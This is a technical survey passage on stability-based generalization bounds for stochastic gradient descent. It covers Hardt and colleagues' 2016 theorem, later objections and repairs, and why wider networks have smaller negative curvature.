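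To test stability directly, Hardt and colleagues trained pairs of networks from the same initial weights on datasets that differed in a single example, and tracked the distance between the two sets of weights, relative to the size of the weights. They published these distances as curves, without a table of values. The distance and the generalization gap tended to rise together. The distance grew faster when the substituted example came at the very start of training, most visibly for AlexNet on ImageNet. The delay argument relies on this effect.

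The evidence supports the mechanism more than the non-convex theorem. The theorem requires step sizes that shrink as $c/t$, but the experiments used constant ones, for which the worst-case recursion allows exponential growth. The measured curves stayed far below that, so the networks were more stable than the assumption of curvature down to $-\beta$ at every step suggests. The 2016 paper does not explain why.

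### What "train faster, generalize better" means

In the title "Train faster, generalize better", "faster" refers to the number and size of the steps, and "better" to a smaller bound on the gap between training loss and test loss. Training time matters only in that fewer steps usually take less time. A small gap is not the same as a small excess risk, and one ICML referee asked Hardt and colleagues to remind readers of this early on. Untrained weights, for example, have an expected gap of exactly zero but are useless for prediction. In the non-convex case, if SGD reaches a low training loss within the permitted number of steps, the test loss will also be low on average. Whether SGD reaches a low training loss depends on the network and the data, and Hardt and colleagues acknowledged that their theory gives no guidance on designing a model that trains stably to one.

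The title also does not mean that slow training generalizes badly, because an upper bound on the generalization gap can grow with $T$ even if the gap does not. Hardt and colleagues asked for lower bounds that would show when the gap does grow, and suggested choosing, among many configurations, the one whose training loss falls fastest. Their theorems alone do not justify that rule, because $G$ and $\beta$ generally differ between architectures, and the one that needs fewer steps can have the larger bound.

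The guarantee also holds only on average over random training sets and random draws of examples. Extending it to almost every training set was harder, because the 2002 method needs a bound of order $1/n$, and the non-convex bound is larger than that whenever $T$ grows with $n$.

The theorems also assume that $G$ and $\beta$ hold for all weights that the runs could reach. For the two-weight network, the slope of the loss in $u$ is $(uv - 1)v$, which has no upper limit, so applying the theorems requires confining the weights or showing that training keeps them small. Activations with a kink, such as the ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, have no finite $\beta$.

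## Objections to the 2016 bound and repairs that do not use width

For non-convex losses, the 2016 theorem requires step sizes that shrink like $c/t$, and it gives the same bound for every dataset. Critics objected that training with such small steps may never fit the data, and that a bound that does not depend on the data cannot explain why a network generalizes on one dataset but not on another. Each repair described here adds an assumption about the data, the loss or the network.

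### Steps too small to fit the data

If no gradient is longer than $G$, step $t$ moves the weights by at most $cG/t$, so after $T$ steps they lie within about $cG(\ln T + 0.58)$ of their starting point. The CIFAR-10 example, where the bound on the gap was 0.028, had $c = 0.1$, $G = 1$ and 2.5 million steps, which gives a distance of 1.5. With the same $c$ and $G$, reaching weights at distance 3 would take at least 6 trillion steps, and reaching distance 10 would take more than $10^{43}$.

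Charles and Papailiopoulos (2017), in *Stability and Generalization of Learning Algorithms that Converge to Global Optima*, made this argument about distance. They added that the standard analysis of SGD on smooth non-convex losses, applied to $1/t$ step sizes, only guarantees a squared gradient norm of order $1/\ln T$. Getting this bound down to $\epsilon$ takes a number of steps exponential in $1/\epsilon$. Actual training may do better than the guarantee, and they noted that $1/t$ step sizes are fast enough for several convex problems.

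Richards and Kuzborskij (2021), in *Stability & Generalisation of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks*, did the calculation for networks. When a wide two-layer network trains with a constant step size $\eta$, its training loss falls by a factor of about $1 - \eta\mu$ per step, where the convergence rate $\mu$ can be as small as about $1/n$. Reaching a training loss of $\epsilon$ then takes about $(n/\eta)\ln(1/\epsilon)$ steps. With $\eta_t = 1/t$ the same reasoning gives

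$$L_S(w_T) \approx \prod_{t=1}^T\Big(1 - \frac{\mu}{t}\Big) \approx \exp\Big(-\mu\sum_{t=1}^T \frac{1}{t}\Big) \approx T^{-\mu},$$

and reaching $\epsilon$ takes $T \approx (1/\epsilon)^{1/\mu} = (1/\epsilon)^n$ steps. For 1,000 examples and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is $10^{1000}$ steps, against about 2,300 with a constant step size of 1.

Taking this many steps also makes the bound on the gap useless. Richards and Kuzborskij quoted the 2016 result in a generous form, $n^{-\alpha}\ln T$ for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which grows only logarithmically in $T$. Substituting $\ln T = n\ln(1/\epsilon)$ gives $n^{1-\alpha}\ln(1/\epsilon)$, which increases with the number of examples.

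The step count $(1/\epsilon)^n$ is a worst case, because $\mu$ describes the direction in which training is slowest. If the labels have only a small component in that direction, the loss falls sooner. For well-spread inputs with $d$ coordinates, $\mu$ is closer to $d/n$ than to $1/n$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so if this formula held for photographs, the exponent would be about 16 instead of 50,000. Cutting the loss tenfold would still take around $10^{16}$ steps.

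In practice $1/t$ steps do perform worse. Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with steps proportional to $1/t$ and to $1/\sqrt{t}$. The $1/\sqrt{t}$ runs trained faster and reached better accuracy. The published curves show only accuracy, so they do not test any bound on the generalization gap.

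### One bound for true and random labels

In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues trained standard networks on CIFAR-10 with the labels replaced by random ones. The networks still fitted the training set perfectly. Since CIFAR-10 has ten classes, no model can do better than 90% error on new random labels, so the gap between training and test error was 90 percentage points. Two of the colleagues, Hardt and Recht, had written the 2016 stability paper with Singer.

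Uniform stability takes the worst case over all datasets, including randomly labelled ones. Suppose a training procedure has a uniform stability constant of 0.05, and any model has an expected loss of 0.9 on a new example with a random label. Then the training loss on random labels must average at least 0.85. This means that whenever the 2016 theorem gives a small bound, SGD with the step sizes used in that bound cannot memorize random labels. Networks trained in the ordinary way can memorize them, so uniform stability cannot give a useful bound for ordinary training.

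An informative bound has to depend on the data. Lei and colleagues point to the NTK approach, which lies outside stability theory and gives a complexity measure that distinguishes true labels from random ones.

### Curvature at the starting point

Kuzborskij and Lampert (2017), in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, cited the random-label result as a reason to weaken the definition of stability. Their version, on-average stability, averages over random datasets and test points instead of taking the worst of each. This still bounds the expected generalization gap, because the swapping identity involves only averages.

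They kept the steps $c/t$ and assumed that SGD makes at most one pass over shuffled data, that the loss lies in $[0,1]$, and that the Hessian changes at a bounded rate as the weights move. Their non-convex bound is

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1 + 1/(c\beta_0)}{n}\,(2cG^2)^{\frac{1}{1+c\beta_0}}\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L(w_T)]\;T\big)^{\frac{c\beta_0}{1+c\beta_0}}.$$

The formula differs from the 2016 theorem in two ways. First, it replaces $\beta$, the largest curvature anywhere, with a local curvature $\beta_0$. Up to logarithmic factors, $\beta_0$ is the average size of the Hessian at the initial weights, plus a term that grows with the initial test loss and the noise in the gradients, and it never exceeds $\beta$. Second, it includes the factor $\mathbb{E}[L(w_T)]$, which comes from the delay argument. If the runs draw the differing example early, the 2016 proof bounds the difference in their losses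 by 1, the largest possible value. For a nonnegative loss, the difference is at most the first run's loss, which is small on average if training succeeds.

The bound is smaller when training starts at a point with low loss and low curvature, so Kuzborskij and Lampert proposed using it to decide which of several pre-trained models to fine-tune on a new task. In the convex case, this means picking the model with the lowest training loss on that task. They also showed that if one full pass over the data ends with vanishing training loss, the expected generalization gap is of order $1/n$ instead of $n^{-1/(1+c\beta_0)}$.

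On MNIST, with a convolutional network of 18,000 weights, the non-convex bound was about ten times smaller than the 2016 bound, and starting from partly trained weights made it smaller still. But the experiment violated the theorem's condition that $c$ be at most $1/(4(2\beta\ln T)^2)$. With $\beta$ estimated at about 1,692 and a run of 1,000 steps, the largest allowed $c$ is about $5 \times 10^{-10}$. The experiment used $10^{-3}$, so the plotted values are not guarantees.

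Because the bound contains the test loss, it can be larger for random labels than for true ones. The step-size objection still fully applies, since the theorem needs even smaller steps than the 2016 theorem and covers only a single pass.

### Losses on which every stationary point is a minimum

Charles and Papailiopoulos took another route and assumed that training succeeds. Their condition on the loss is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. A training loss with minimum $L_S^*$ satisfies it with constant $\mu > 0$ if

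$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|\nabla L_S(w)\|^2 \ge \mu\,\big(L_S(w) - L_S^*\big)$$

for all $w$ in the region of interest. Wherever the loss is above its minimum, the gradient is then not zero, so gradient descent cannot get stuck. Strongly convex losses satisfy the condition, but so do some non-convex ones. For the two-weight network with loss $\frac12(uv-1)^2$, half the squared gradient length equals $(u^2 + v^2)$ times the loss. The condition holds with $\mu = 1$ outside the unit circle and fails only at the origin, which is a stationary point but not a minimum. Charles and Papailiopoulos proved that deep networks with linear activations satisfy it wherever no weight matrix is close to singular.

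Under the PL condition, a point where the gradient has length $g$ lies within $g/\mu$ of some minimizer. Let $w'$ minimize the training loss on $S'$. The gradient of $L_{S'}$ at $w'$ is zero, and the gradient of $L_S$ differs from it by at most $2G/n$, because the datasets share all but one example. Some minimizer of $L_S$ therefore lies within $2G/(\mu n)$ of $w'$, and the losses of the two models differ by at most

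$$\varepsilon \le \frac{2G^2}{\mu n}.$$

Stopping with the training loss $\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$ above the minimum adds a term of order $G\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{opt}}/\mu}$. The argument does not depend on step sizes, so it covers constant steps and any method that converges.

The proof needs a further assumption, because the minimizer of $L_S$ nearest to $w'$ need not be the one that training on $S$ finds. In the two-weight network, every point on the curve $uv = 1$ is a minimizer, and two runs could end far apart on it. Charles and Papailiopoulos assumed that the two minimizers match. They called this assumption "extremely strict" and left removing it for general non-convex losses as an open problem. Without it, they proved a similar bound for pointwise hypothesis stability, a weaker notion that compares losses only on the example that changes. The resulting high-probability guarantee scales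 with $1/\sqrt{\delta}$, where $\delta$ is the probability that it fails.

Richards and Kuzborskij found a more basic problem for networks. Gradient descent on a sufficiently wide network satisfies a PL condition along its path, with $\mu$ determined by the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK matrix of the training inputs. For smooth losses the bound takes the form $\beta/(\mu n)$. The ratio $\beta/\mu$ acts as a condition number of the NTK matrix and grows like $n/d$ for well-spread inputs. The two factors of $n$ then cancel, so more data does not lower the bound. The NTK matrix also depends only on the inputs, so the bound is the same for true and random labels. When a wide network fits random labels, its generalization gap is large, so the constants omitted from this estimate must be large enough to cover that gap.

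The PL condition excludes losses with several separate valleys, where full gradient descent can be unstable. Hardt and colleagues had suspected this instability, and Charles and Papailiopoulos gave an example with a single weight $w$. The model predicts $w^2x^2 + wx$, and the loss is the squared error. All but one of the training examples are split evenly between $(x, y) = (-1, 1)$ and $(-\frac12, 1)$. The average loss has two valleys separated by a local maximum at $w \approx 0.598$.

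The leftover example, the only one on which the two datasets differ, tilts the top of the ridge to the left in one dataset and to the right in the other. Full gradient descent that starts near the top therefore rolls into a different valley for each dataset, and the losses on some example end up at least $\frac12$ apart, whatever the size of the dataset. With SGD at step size 1, both runs first draw the same ordinary example with probability $1 - 1/n$. Its slope of about 0.49 carries them off the ridge on the same side, so the stability constant is of order $1/n$. However, the leftover example has a weight of only $1/n$ in the average, so the stretch of ridge from which the two gradient descent runs reach different valleys has a width of order $1/n$, and a random starting point would rarely fall there.

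### Averaging over the data

Lei and Ying (2020), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, introduced on-average model stability, which measures the distance between weight vectors. With $S^{(i)}$ denoting $S$ after a fresh example $z_i'$ replaces $z_i$, an algorithm $A$ is on-average model $\varepsilon$-stable if

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \|A(S) - A(S^{(i)})\|^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2.$$

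The definition leads to a bound on the gap that shrinks with the training loss. The expected gap is exactly the average of $\ell(A(S); z_i') - \ell(A(S^{(i)}); z_i')$, by the swapping argument. Writing $D_i$ for the distance between the two weight vectors, smoothness bounds this difference by

$$\|\nabla \ell(A(S^{(i)}); z_i')\|\,D_i + \frac{\beta}{2}D_i^2.$$

The gradient is the one at the model that trained on $z_i'$. For a smooth loss that is never negative, a small loss forces a small gradient. Moving a distance $g/\beta$ downhill from a point with slope $g$ lowers the loss by at least $g^2/(2\beta)$, and the loss cannot fall below zero, so $g^2 \le 2\beta\ell$. On average, the loss of $A(S^{(i)})$ on $z_i'$ is simply the training loss. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the lemma:

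$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(A(S)) - L_S(A(S))\big] \le \varepsilon\sqrt{2\beta\,\mathbb{E}[L_S(A(S))]} + \frac{\beta\varepsilon^2}{2}.$$

In the coin-toss example, where the algorithm returns the average of $n$ tosses, $\varepsilon^2 = 1/(2n^2)$ and the average training loss is close to $\frac14$. For large $n$, the lemma bounds the generalization gap by about $0.71/n$. The true gap is $0.5/n$, and uniform stability gives a bound of $2/n$.

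The lemma needs no finite $G$, so it covers the squared loss on unbounded weights. It also does not need convexity, which Lei and Ying used only to estimate $\varepsilon$ for SGD. In that estimate, a step on the differing example moves the weights by at most $\eta\sqrt{2\beta\ell}$ instead of $\eta G$, so $\varepsilon$ depends on the training losses along the way. If the best model has a test loss of zero, SGD reaches an excess risk of order $1/n$ instead of the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$. With random labels, the training loss stays high for longer, which makes both the steps and the bound larger.

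This answers the random-label objection for convex losses. For a network, one still has to bound $\varepsilon$ without shrinking the steps to $1/t$. Lei and colleagues used the lemma as their starting point for doing this in two-layer networks.

### Kinks, unlucky samples and tightness

On losses with kinks, such as the hinge loss $\max(0, 1-u)$ of support vector machines, a shared gradient step can push the two runs apart, but convexity limits how far. The difference between a convex function's gradients at two points has a nonnegative inner product with the difference between the points, so one shared step adds at most $4\eta^2G^2$ to the squared distance between the runs. Over $T$ steps, kinks contribute at most $2\eta G\sqrt{T}$ to the distance, and the steps on the differing example add about $2\eta GT/n$.

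Bassily, Feldman and colleagues' 2020 analysis of non-smooth convex losses relies on this trade-off. With $T = n^2$ steps of size about $n^{-3/2}$, both contributions and the optimization error are of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. For 50,000 examples, this means 50,000 passes with steps near $10^{-7}$. Lei and Ying also found that about $n^2$ steps give the optimal rate for the hinge loss. They showed how the benefit of a low training loss shrinks as the loss function becomes less smooth. For the hinge loss, their bound on the gap is of order $\varepsilon$ however low the training loss is.

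Other work improved the guarantees that hold for almost every training set. Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High Probability Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms with Nearly Optimal Rate*, removed the factor $\sqrt{n}$ that multiplies $\varepsilon$ in Bousquet and Elisseeff's 2002 bound, at the cost of logarithms. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2020), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, sharpened the result. For a loss between 0 and $M$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the gap is at most a constant times

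$$\varepsilon\,\ln n\,\ln(1/\delta) + M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

With $n = 50{,}000$, $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt{n}$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the $\varepsilon$ term is 4.9 in the 2002 bound and 0.15, before multiplying by the constant, in the new one. The theorem still requires a uniform stability constant, so the random-label objection still applies.

Yikai Zhang and colleagues proved that the 2016 bounds are tight for convex losses and improved the bound for non-convex losses. According to a comparison by Ma and colleagues, the improved bound still needs step sizes of order $1/t$. Two runs with constant step sizes can separate exponentially fast on a smooth non-convex loss, so a proof for larger steps must use another property, such as the PL condition or the weak negative curvature of wide networks.

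Some work aims for a small gradient of the test loss, which is a weaker guarantee than a low test loss. Lei (2023), in *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Optimization with Nonconvex and Nonsmooth Problems*, bounded the difference between the gradients of the training and test losses. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, extended this to gradient noise with infinite variance. If only the $p$-th moment of the noise is finite, for $p$ between 1 and 2, the part of their bound that does not depend on stability falls like $n^{-(p-1)/p}$, which is $1/\sqrt{n}$ at $p = 2$ and $n^{-1/3}$ at $p = 1.5$. When the gradient of the test loss is small, the weights are near a stationary point of that loss, which may be a poor model.

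### Measuring directions instead of distances

Ma and colleagues' analysis of multi-pass SGD allows steps of order $1/\sqrt{t}$ by using a symmetry of certain networks. A network is homogeneous of degree $H$ if multiplying all its weights by $c > 0$ multiplies its output by $c^H$. A three-layer ReLU network without constant terms has $H = 3$. Adding any number of layers with normalized weights before these three leaves $H$ unchanged, because rescaling the normalized layers' weights does not affect the output. In a two-class problem with labels $\pm1$, the sign of the output decides the class, so only the direction $v = w/\|w\|$ of the weights matters. Ma and colleagues therefore compare the directions of the two runs and measure both training and test loss at $v$.

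Their main theorem concerns the loss

$$\ell(w; x, y) = \max\{0, -y f_w(x)\},$$

which is zero for a correct prediction and grows in proportion to the output for a wrong one. It inherits the network's homogeneity, so its gradient at $w$ is $\|w\|^{H-1}$ times its gradient at $v$. Dividing the update by $\|w\|$ shows that a step of size $\eta_t$ on the weights acts on the direction like a step of size

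$$\tilde\eta_t = \eta_t\,\|w_t\|^{H-2}.$$

When the weights are short and $H > 2$, a large step turns the direction only a little.

The loss makes the weights shorter. By Euler's identity for homogeneous functions, the inner product of $w$ with the gradient is $H\ell(w)$, which is never negative, so a gradient step pulls the weights towards zero. How fast they shrink depends on the loss at $v$, and here the theorem needs its unusual assumption. Let $s$ be the noise level, defined as the lowest test loss that any direction can reach, which label noise is supposed to keep above zero. Ma and colleagues assume that the training loss at $v_t$ stays above $s/2$ throughout training. For small enough effective steps, this gives

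$$\mathbb{E}\|w_{t+1}\|^2 \le \big(1 - \tfrac12 Hs\,\tilde\eta_t\big)\,\mathbb{E}\|w_t\|^2.$$

With $\tilde\eta_t = 2c/(Hs(t+1))$ and $c \ge 1$, the expected squared length of the weights falls at least as fast as $1/(t+1)$. The step size for the weights is $\tilde\eta_t/\|w_t\|^{H-2}$, which on average is at least of order $t^{(H-4)/2}$, or $1/\sqrt{t}$ for $H = 3$. This schedule depends on the length of the weights during the run, so it can't be set in advance, and the theorem guarantees only that suitable step sizes exist.

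From there the proof follows the 2016 one, with directions in place of weights and effective steps of order $1/t$. Projecting back onto the unit sphere can stretch distances a little at each step, by a factor of $1$ plus a constant over $t$, which the recursion absorbs. If the loss on the sphere is at most $M$, has slope at most $G$ and is $\beta$-smooth, the result is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}] \le \frac{1 + 1/a}{n}\Big(\frac{8cG^2}{Hs}\Big)^{\frac{1}{a+1}}\,T^{\frac{a}{a+1}}, \qquad a = \frac{4c}{s}\Big(M + \frac{\beta}{H}\Big).$$

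A version for ReLU networks allows gradients to differ slightly from those of a smooth function, but it adds a term that is harmless only if the difference is of order $1/n$.

The constant $a$ corresponds to $\beta c$ in the 2016 bound, and it is large. Since $M$ is at least $s$, $a$ is at least 4, so the number of steps has to grow more slowly than $n^{1.25}$. In an example from Ma and colleagues, with $H = 3$, $s = 1$, $M \approx 2.8$ and $\beta \approx 17$, $a$ is about 34. With 50,000 examples, $n^{1+1/34}$ steps are then about 1.4 passes over the data, up to constants. A variant of the theorem that uses on-average model stability removes the limit on the slope and allows somewhat more steps. Both versions of the bound get worse as the labels become cleaner, because $s$ is in the denominator.

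The assumption on the training loss excludes memorization. Ma and colleagues justify it by noting that the test loss is never below $s$, so a training loss below $s/2$ would leave a gap of at least $s/2$. That is correct, but the theorem then assumes part of what a generalization bound should prove, and it does not cover networks trained to zero loss.

A positive $s$ is also hard to guarantee. In a network with three unnormalized layers, setting the last layer to zero and keeping the others makes the output and the loss 0 on every input, even with noisy labels, so the minimum loss over all directions is 0. The proof still works if the training loss stays above a positive level along SGD's path, but label noise alone does not ensure this. With very small steps, the squared lengths of the unnormalized layers all fall by the same amount, so a layer that starts shorter than the others approaches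 zero first.

The step-size objection still applies in a weaker form, because the direction turns by steps of order $1/t$. In response, Ma and colleagues prove that the difference between the training loss and its minimum shrinks like a power of $1/T$ under their steps, and like a power of $1/\ln T$ under some schedules of order $1/t$. They also report that, on a three-layer ReLU network, steps proportional to $1/(t\|w_t\|)$ reached about the same training accuracy as $1/\sqrt{t}$ steps, and that both reached higher accuracy than $1/t$ steps. The convergence theorem assumes a PL condition on the sphere with a constant $\mu$ greater than $4H^2M$. In the worked example, which was supposed to show fast training and a small generalization gap together, this threshold is about 102 and $\mu$ is about 19.7, so the theorem does not apply.

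## Why wider networks have less negative curvature: the finding of 2020–2021

None of these repairs uses the width of the network. When the step size is at most $2/\beta$, only negative curvature can push two runs apart on a shared example, and the 2016 proof allows for curvature as low as $-\beta$. This is far too pessimistic for a wide network with a smooth activation, because the most negative curvature of its loss has magnitude at most a constant over $\sqrt{m}$. The proof of this bound takes only a few lines of calculus.

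### Splitting the Hessian of the loss

The loss on one example depends on the weights only through the network's output. Write it as $\ell(w; z) = g(f_w(x))$, where $g$ is a convex function that depends on the label. For the logistic loss, $g(f) = \log(1 + e^{-yf})$. Applying the chain rule twice gives

$$\nabla^2 \ell = g''(f)\,\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top + g'(f)\,\nabla^2 f.$$

The $g''$ term comes from the curvature of the loss function. Along a direction $u$ it contributes $g''(f)\langle \nabla f, u\rangle^2$, which is never negative because $g$ is convex. Any negative curvature must therefore come from $g'(f)\,\nabla^2 f$, the slope of the loss with respect to the network's output times the network's Hessian.

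In the two-weight network with output $f = uv$ and loss $\frac12(uv-1)^2$, the gradient $\nabla f = (v, u)$ is zero at the origin, so the loss's negative curvature there comes entirely from the term containing the network's own Hessian. At $u = v = 1$, the slope $g'$ of the loss with respect to the output is zero, so only the term with $g''$ remains.

The Hessian of the training loss is the average of these Hessians over the examples. Its smallest eigenvalue is at least as large as the smallest eigenvalue that any of these matrices has, so a lower bound on the eigenvalues that holds for every example also holds for the training loss.

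### One block per neuron

Take the two-layer network with scaling $1/\sqrt m$, output weights $a_k$ fixed at $\pm1$, and only the first layer trained. Its output is a sum over neurons, and the term for neuron $k$ depends only on that neuron's weights $w_k$. A second derivative that mixes the weights of two neurons is therefore zero. The network's Hessian consists of $m$ blocks along the diagonal, one per neuron, and the block for neuron $k$ is

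$$\frac{a_k}{\sqrt m}\,\sigma''(\langle w_k, x\rangle)\; x x^\top.$$

The matrix $xx^\top$ has one nonzero eigenvalue, $\|x\|^2$. The eigenvalues of a block-diagonal matrix are those of its blocks, so a new neuron adds eigenvalues to the list without adding to the size of the others. If the second derivative of the activation is at most $B_2$ in absolute value, and the slope of the loss is at most $s$, then

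$$\rho \le \frac{s\,B_2\,\|x\|^2}{\sqrt m}.$$

The absolute value of the hyperbolic tangent's second derivative is largest at inputs of about $\pm0.66$, where it equals $4/(3\sqrt3) \approx 0.77$. With the logistic loss, whose slope is at most 1, and inputs of length at most 1, $\rho$ is therefore at most $0.77/\sqrt m$.

The gradient of this network has length at most 1 and $g''$ is at most $1/4$, so the smoothness constant $\beta$ is at most $0.25 + 0.77/\sqrt m$. This bound falls toward 0.25, not zero, as the network widens. When $\eta \le 2/\beta$, a gradient step multiplies the distance between two weight vectors by at most $1 + \eta\rho$. The last column of the table shows this factor compounded over 100 steps with $\eta = 1$.

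| Width $m$ | Bound on $\rho$ | Bound on $\beta$ | Largest growth in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.077 | 0.33 | 1,700 |
| 10,000 | 0.0077 | 0.26 | 2.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00077 | 0.25 | 1.08 |

With the factor $1 + \eta\beta$ from the 2016 proof, the last column would be above five billion at every width.

For a single example, the order $1/\sqrt m$ cannot be improved. Suppose $\|x\| = 1$ and the initial weights are independent standard normals. Then each $\langle w_k, x\rangle$ is also standard normal, and in a network of 10,000 neurons more than a thousand of these inputs lie within 0.1 of $\pm0.66$, where the activation curves most. About half of those neurons have the sign that makes the curvature of the loss negative. When the output is near zero, the slope of the logistic loss is about $0.5$, so the Hessian of the loss has an eigenvalue of about $-0.0038$ or lower. The term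 with $g''$ adds about $0.1/m$ along the weights of one neuron, which is too little to cancel the negative curvature.

### Why the gradient does not shrink as well

The factor $1/\sqrt m$ would achieve little if it shrank the gradient and the curvature together, because the network would then simply learn more slowly. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, explained why the two scale differently. The squared length of the gradient is a sum over neurons,

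$$\|\nabla f\|^2 = \frac{\|x\|^2}{m}\sum_{k=1}^m \sigma'(\langle w_k, x\rangle)^2,$$

and for the hyperbolic tangent with standard normal weights and $\|x\| = 1$ it is about 0.46 at any large width. The norm of the Hessian is a maximum over neurons, and each neuron contributes at most $0.77/\sqrt m$. Liu and colleagues trace both facts to the derivatives of the output with respect to the neurons' activities, which are all $\pm1/\sqrt m$. As a vector, these derivatives have length 1, but the largest entry is only $1/\sqrt m$.

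Suppose the weights move a total distance of 1, spread evenly over the $m$ neurons. Each neuron's weights then move by $1/\sqrt m$. To first order, this changes the output by about $1/m$ per neuron, and if the changes have the same sign, they add up to about 1. The second-order changes are about $1/m^{1.5}$ per neuron and add up to at most about $1/\sqrt m$.

A network with a small Hessian is close to a linear function of its weights. By Taylor's theorem, within a distance $R$ of the starting point the tanh network differs from its linear approximation by at most $0.385\,R^2/\sqrt m$. For $m = 10{,}000$, this bound is 0.004 at $R = 1$ and 0.4 at $R = 10$. The gradient changes by at most $0.77R/\sqrt m$ over the same distance, so each entry of the NTK changes by at most twice that amount, which is 0.015 at $R = 1$ for the same $m$.

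This explains why the NTK stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width, as Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler found when they introduced it in 2018. Liu and colleagues observed that the kernel is constant if and only if the network is linear in its weights. A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so its kernel is constant. Conversely, a constant kernel means that the gradient has the same length everywhere, and a differentiable function on the whole weight space with this property has to be linear. Constant gradient length on only part of the space is not enough. For example, the distance to a fixed point has a gradient of length 1 in any ball that excludes the point, but it is not linear there. For a bounded region, Liu and colleagues therefore use the Hessian, which gives the implication they need, that a small Hessian keeps the kernel nearly constant.

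### How far the weights move

Many researchers had explained the constant kernel by saying that the weights of a wide network barely move. Liu and colleagues objected that this depends on how one measures the movement. Each single weight changes by about $1/\sqrt m$, which vanishes as the network widens. The distance between the initial and the final weight vector does not vanish. It is at least

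$$\frac{|f_{w_0}(x) - y|}{\sup_w \|\nabla f_w(x)\|}$$

if training fits the target $y$ exactly. In the tanh network the denominator is at most 1, so an output that has to change by 1 requires a distance of at least 1, however many neurons there are. The error of the linear approximation depends on this distance, so the small Hessian is what makes it small.

They also distinguished their result from "lazy training", a mechanism that Chizat, Oyallon and Bach had described in 2019. There the criterion for staying near the linear approximation is that

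$$\|f(w_0) - y\|\;\frac{\|\nabla^2 f(w_0)\|}{\|\nabla f(w_0)\|^2}$$

is much smaller than 1. If the initial output is zero, multiplying the network by a large constant $\alpha$ makes this happen for almost any model, because it is equivalent to dividing the target by $\alpha$. The weights then hardly have to move. In a wide network with the usual random initialization, the error $\|f(w_0) - y\|$ stays of order 1, and it is the ratio of the Hessian to the squared gradient that becomes small.

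Liu and colleagues extended the $1/\sqrt m$ scaling to deep fully connected, convolutional and residual networks (residual networks add a layer's input to its output). Here $m$ is the width of the narrowest hidden layer. The result is weaker than the one for two layers because it holds with high probability over the random initialization instead of always, covers only a ball of fixed radius around the initial weights, and leaves out logarithms and constants that depend on depth. If every layer can stretch its input by a factor of up to $\Lambda$, one of the constants for a network with $D$ hidden layers is $D(D^2\Lambda^{2D} + D\Lambda^D + 1)$. At $D = 10$ this is 1,110 for $\Lambda = 1$ and about a billion for $\Lambda = 2$. Since the bound depends on the square root of the width, offsetting a constant of a billion would take a width of about $10^{18}$.

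### Non-linear outputs and bottlenecks

Width alone does not make a network linear. Suppose that a non-linear function $\phi$ transforms the output of a wide network, as softmax does when it turns scores into probabilities. The Hessian of $\phi(f)$ is

$$\phi''(f)\,\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top + \phi'(f)\,\nabla^2 f.$$

The part with $\phi''$ is as large as the squared gradient, so it does not shrink with width. Liu and colleagues concluded that such a network does not approach linearity, even though its weights move exactly as the linear-output network's do.

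This is the formula for the Hessian of the loss with $\phi$ in place of $g$. The loss is a non-linear function of a nearly linear network, so it stays curved at any width. If that function is convex, the remaining curvature is positive, and $\rho$ still falls like $1/\sqrt m$. Softmax followed by the cross-entropy loss, the standard choice for several classes, is a convex function of the scores, so its non-linearity does not stop $\rho$ from falling at this rate.

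Other combinations do lose it. Put a hyperbolic tangent on the output and train with the squared loss $\frac12(\tanh f - y)^2$. For $y = 1$, with $t = \tanh f$, the second derivative in $f$ is

$$(1-t)^2(1+t)(1+3t),$$

which is negative whenever $t < -1/3$ and falls to about $-0.96$ near $t = -0.73$. With the squared gradient length of 0.46 from above, the loss has a curvature of about $-0.44$ along the gradient on an example that the network gets this wrong, whether it has a hundred neurons or a million.

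A bottleneck, a narrow layer between wide ones, has a similar effect. Liu and colleagues analysed a network with three hidden layers. The middle layer has a single neuron, and the other two have width $m$ and the activation $\frac12 z^2$. The output depends on the input only through one number $b$. It equals $b^2$ times a random coefficient whose standard deviation at initialization is about 0.87 at any width, so it remains a non-linear function of $b$ as $m$ grows. They proved that the norm of the Hessian stays above a positive constant with high probability.

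They checked both cases on 60 synthetic points in three classes, training until the loss fell below $10^{-4}$ and recording the largest relative change in the kernel. With a linear output, the change shrank steadily as the width rose from 30 to a million. With softmax or a similar non-linear output, it stayed large at every width. When they placed a bottleneck between layers of width 10,000 and widened it from 3 to 1,000, the change fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the bottleneck's width. The experiments used ReLU activations, which the theorems exclude, so they suggest the pattern extends beyond the proofs.

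Even without linearity, gradient descent on a sufficiently wide network reduces the squared loss at an exponential rate if the slope of $\phi$ stays away from zero.

### Richards and Rabbat's theorem

Richards and Rabbat turned the scaling into a statement about the training loss, because they wanted to bound the stability of gradient descent. Their Theorem 3 covers the scaling $1/m^c$ with $c$ between $1/2$ and $1$, any convex loss whose slope in the output is at most $s$, and training of both layers. If the activation has a first derivative of at most $B_1$ and a second derivative of at most $B_2$ in absolute value, then

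$$\rho \le \frac{1}{m^c}\Big(s\,B_2\,\|a\|_\infty\,\|\hat\Sigma\| + 2\,s\,B_1\sqrt{\|\hat\Sigma\|}\Big),$$

where $\|a\|_\infty$ is the largest output weight in absolute value and $\|\hat\Sigma\|$ is the largest eigenvalue of $\hat\Sigma = \frac1n\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$.

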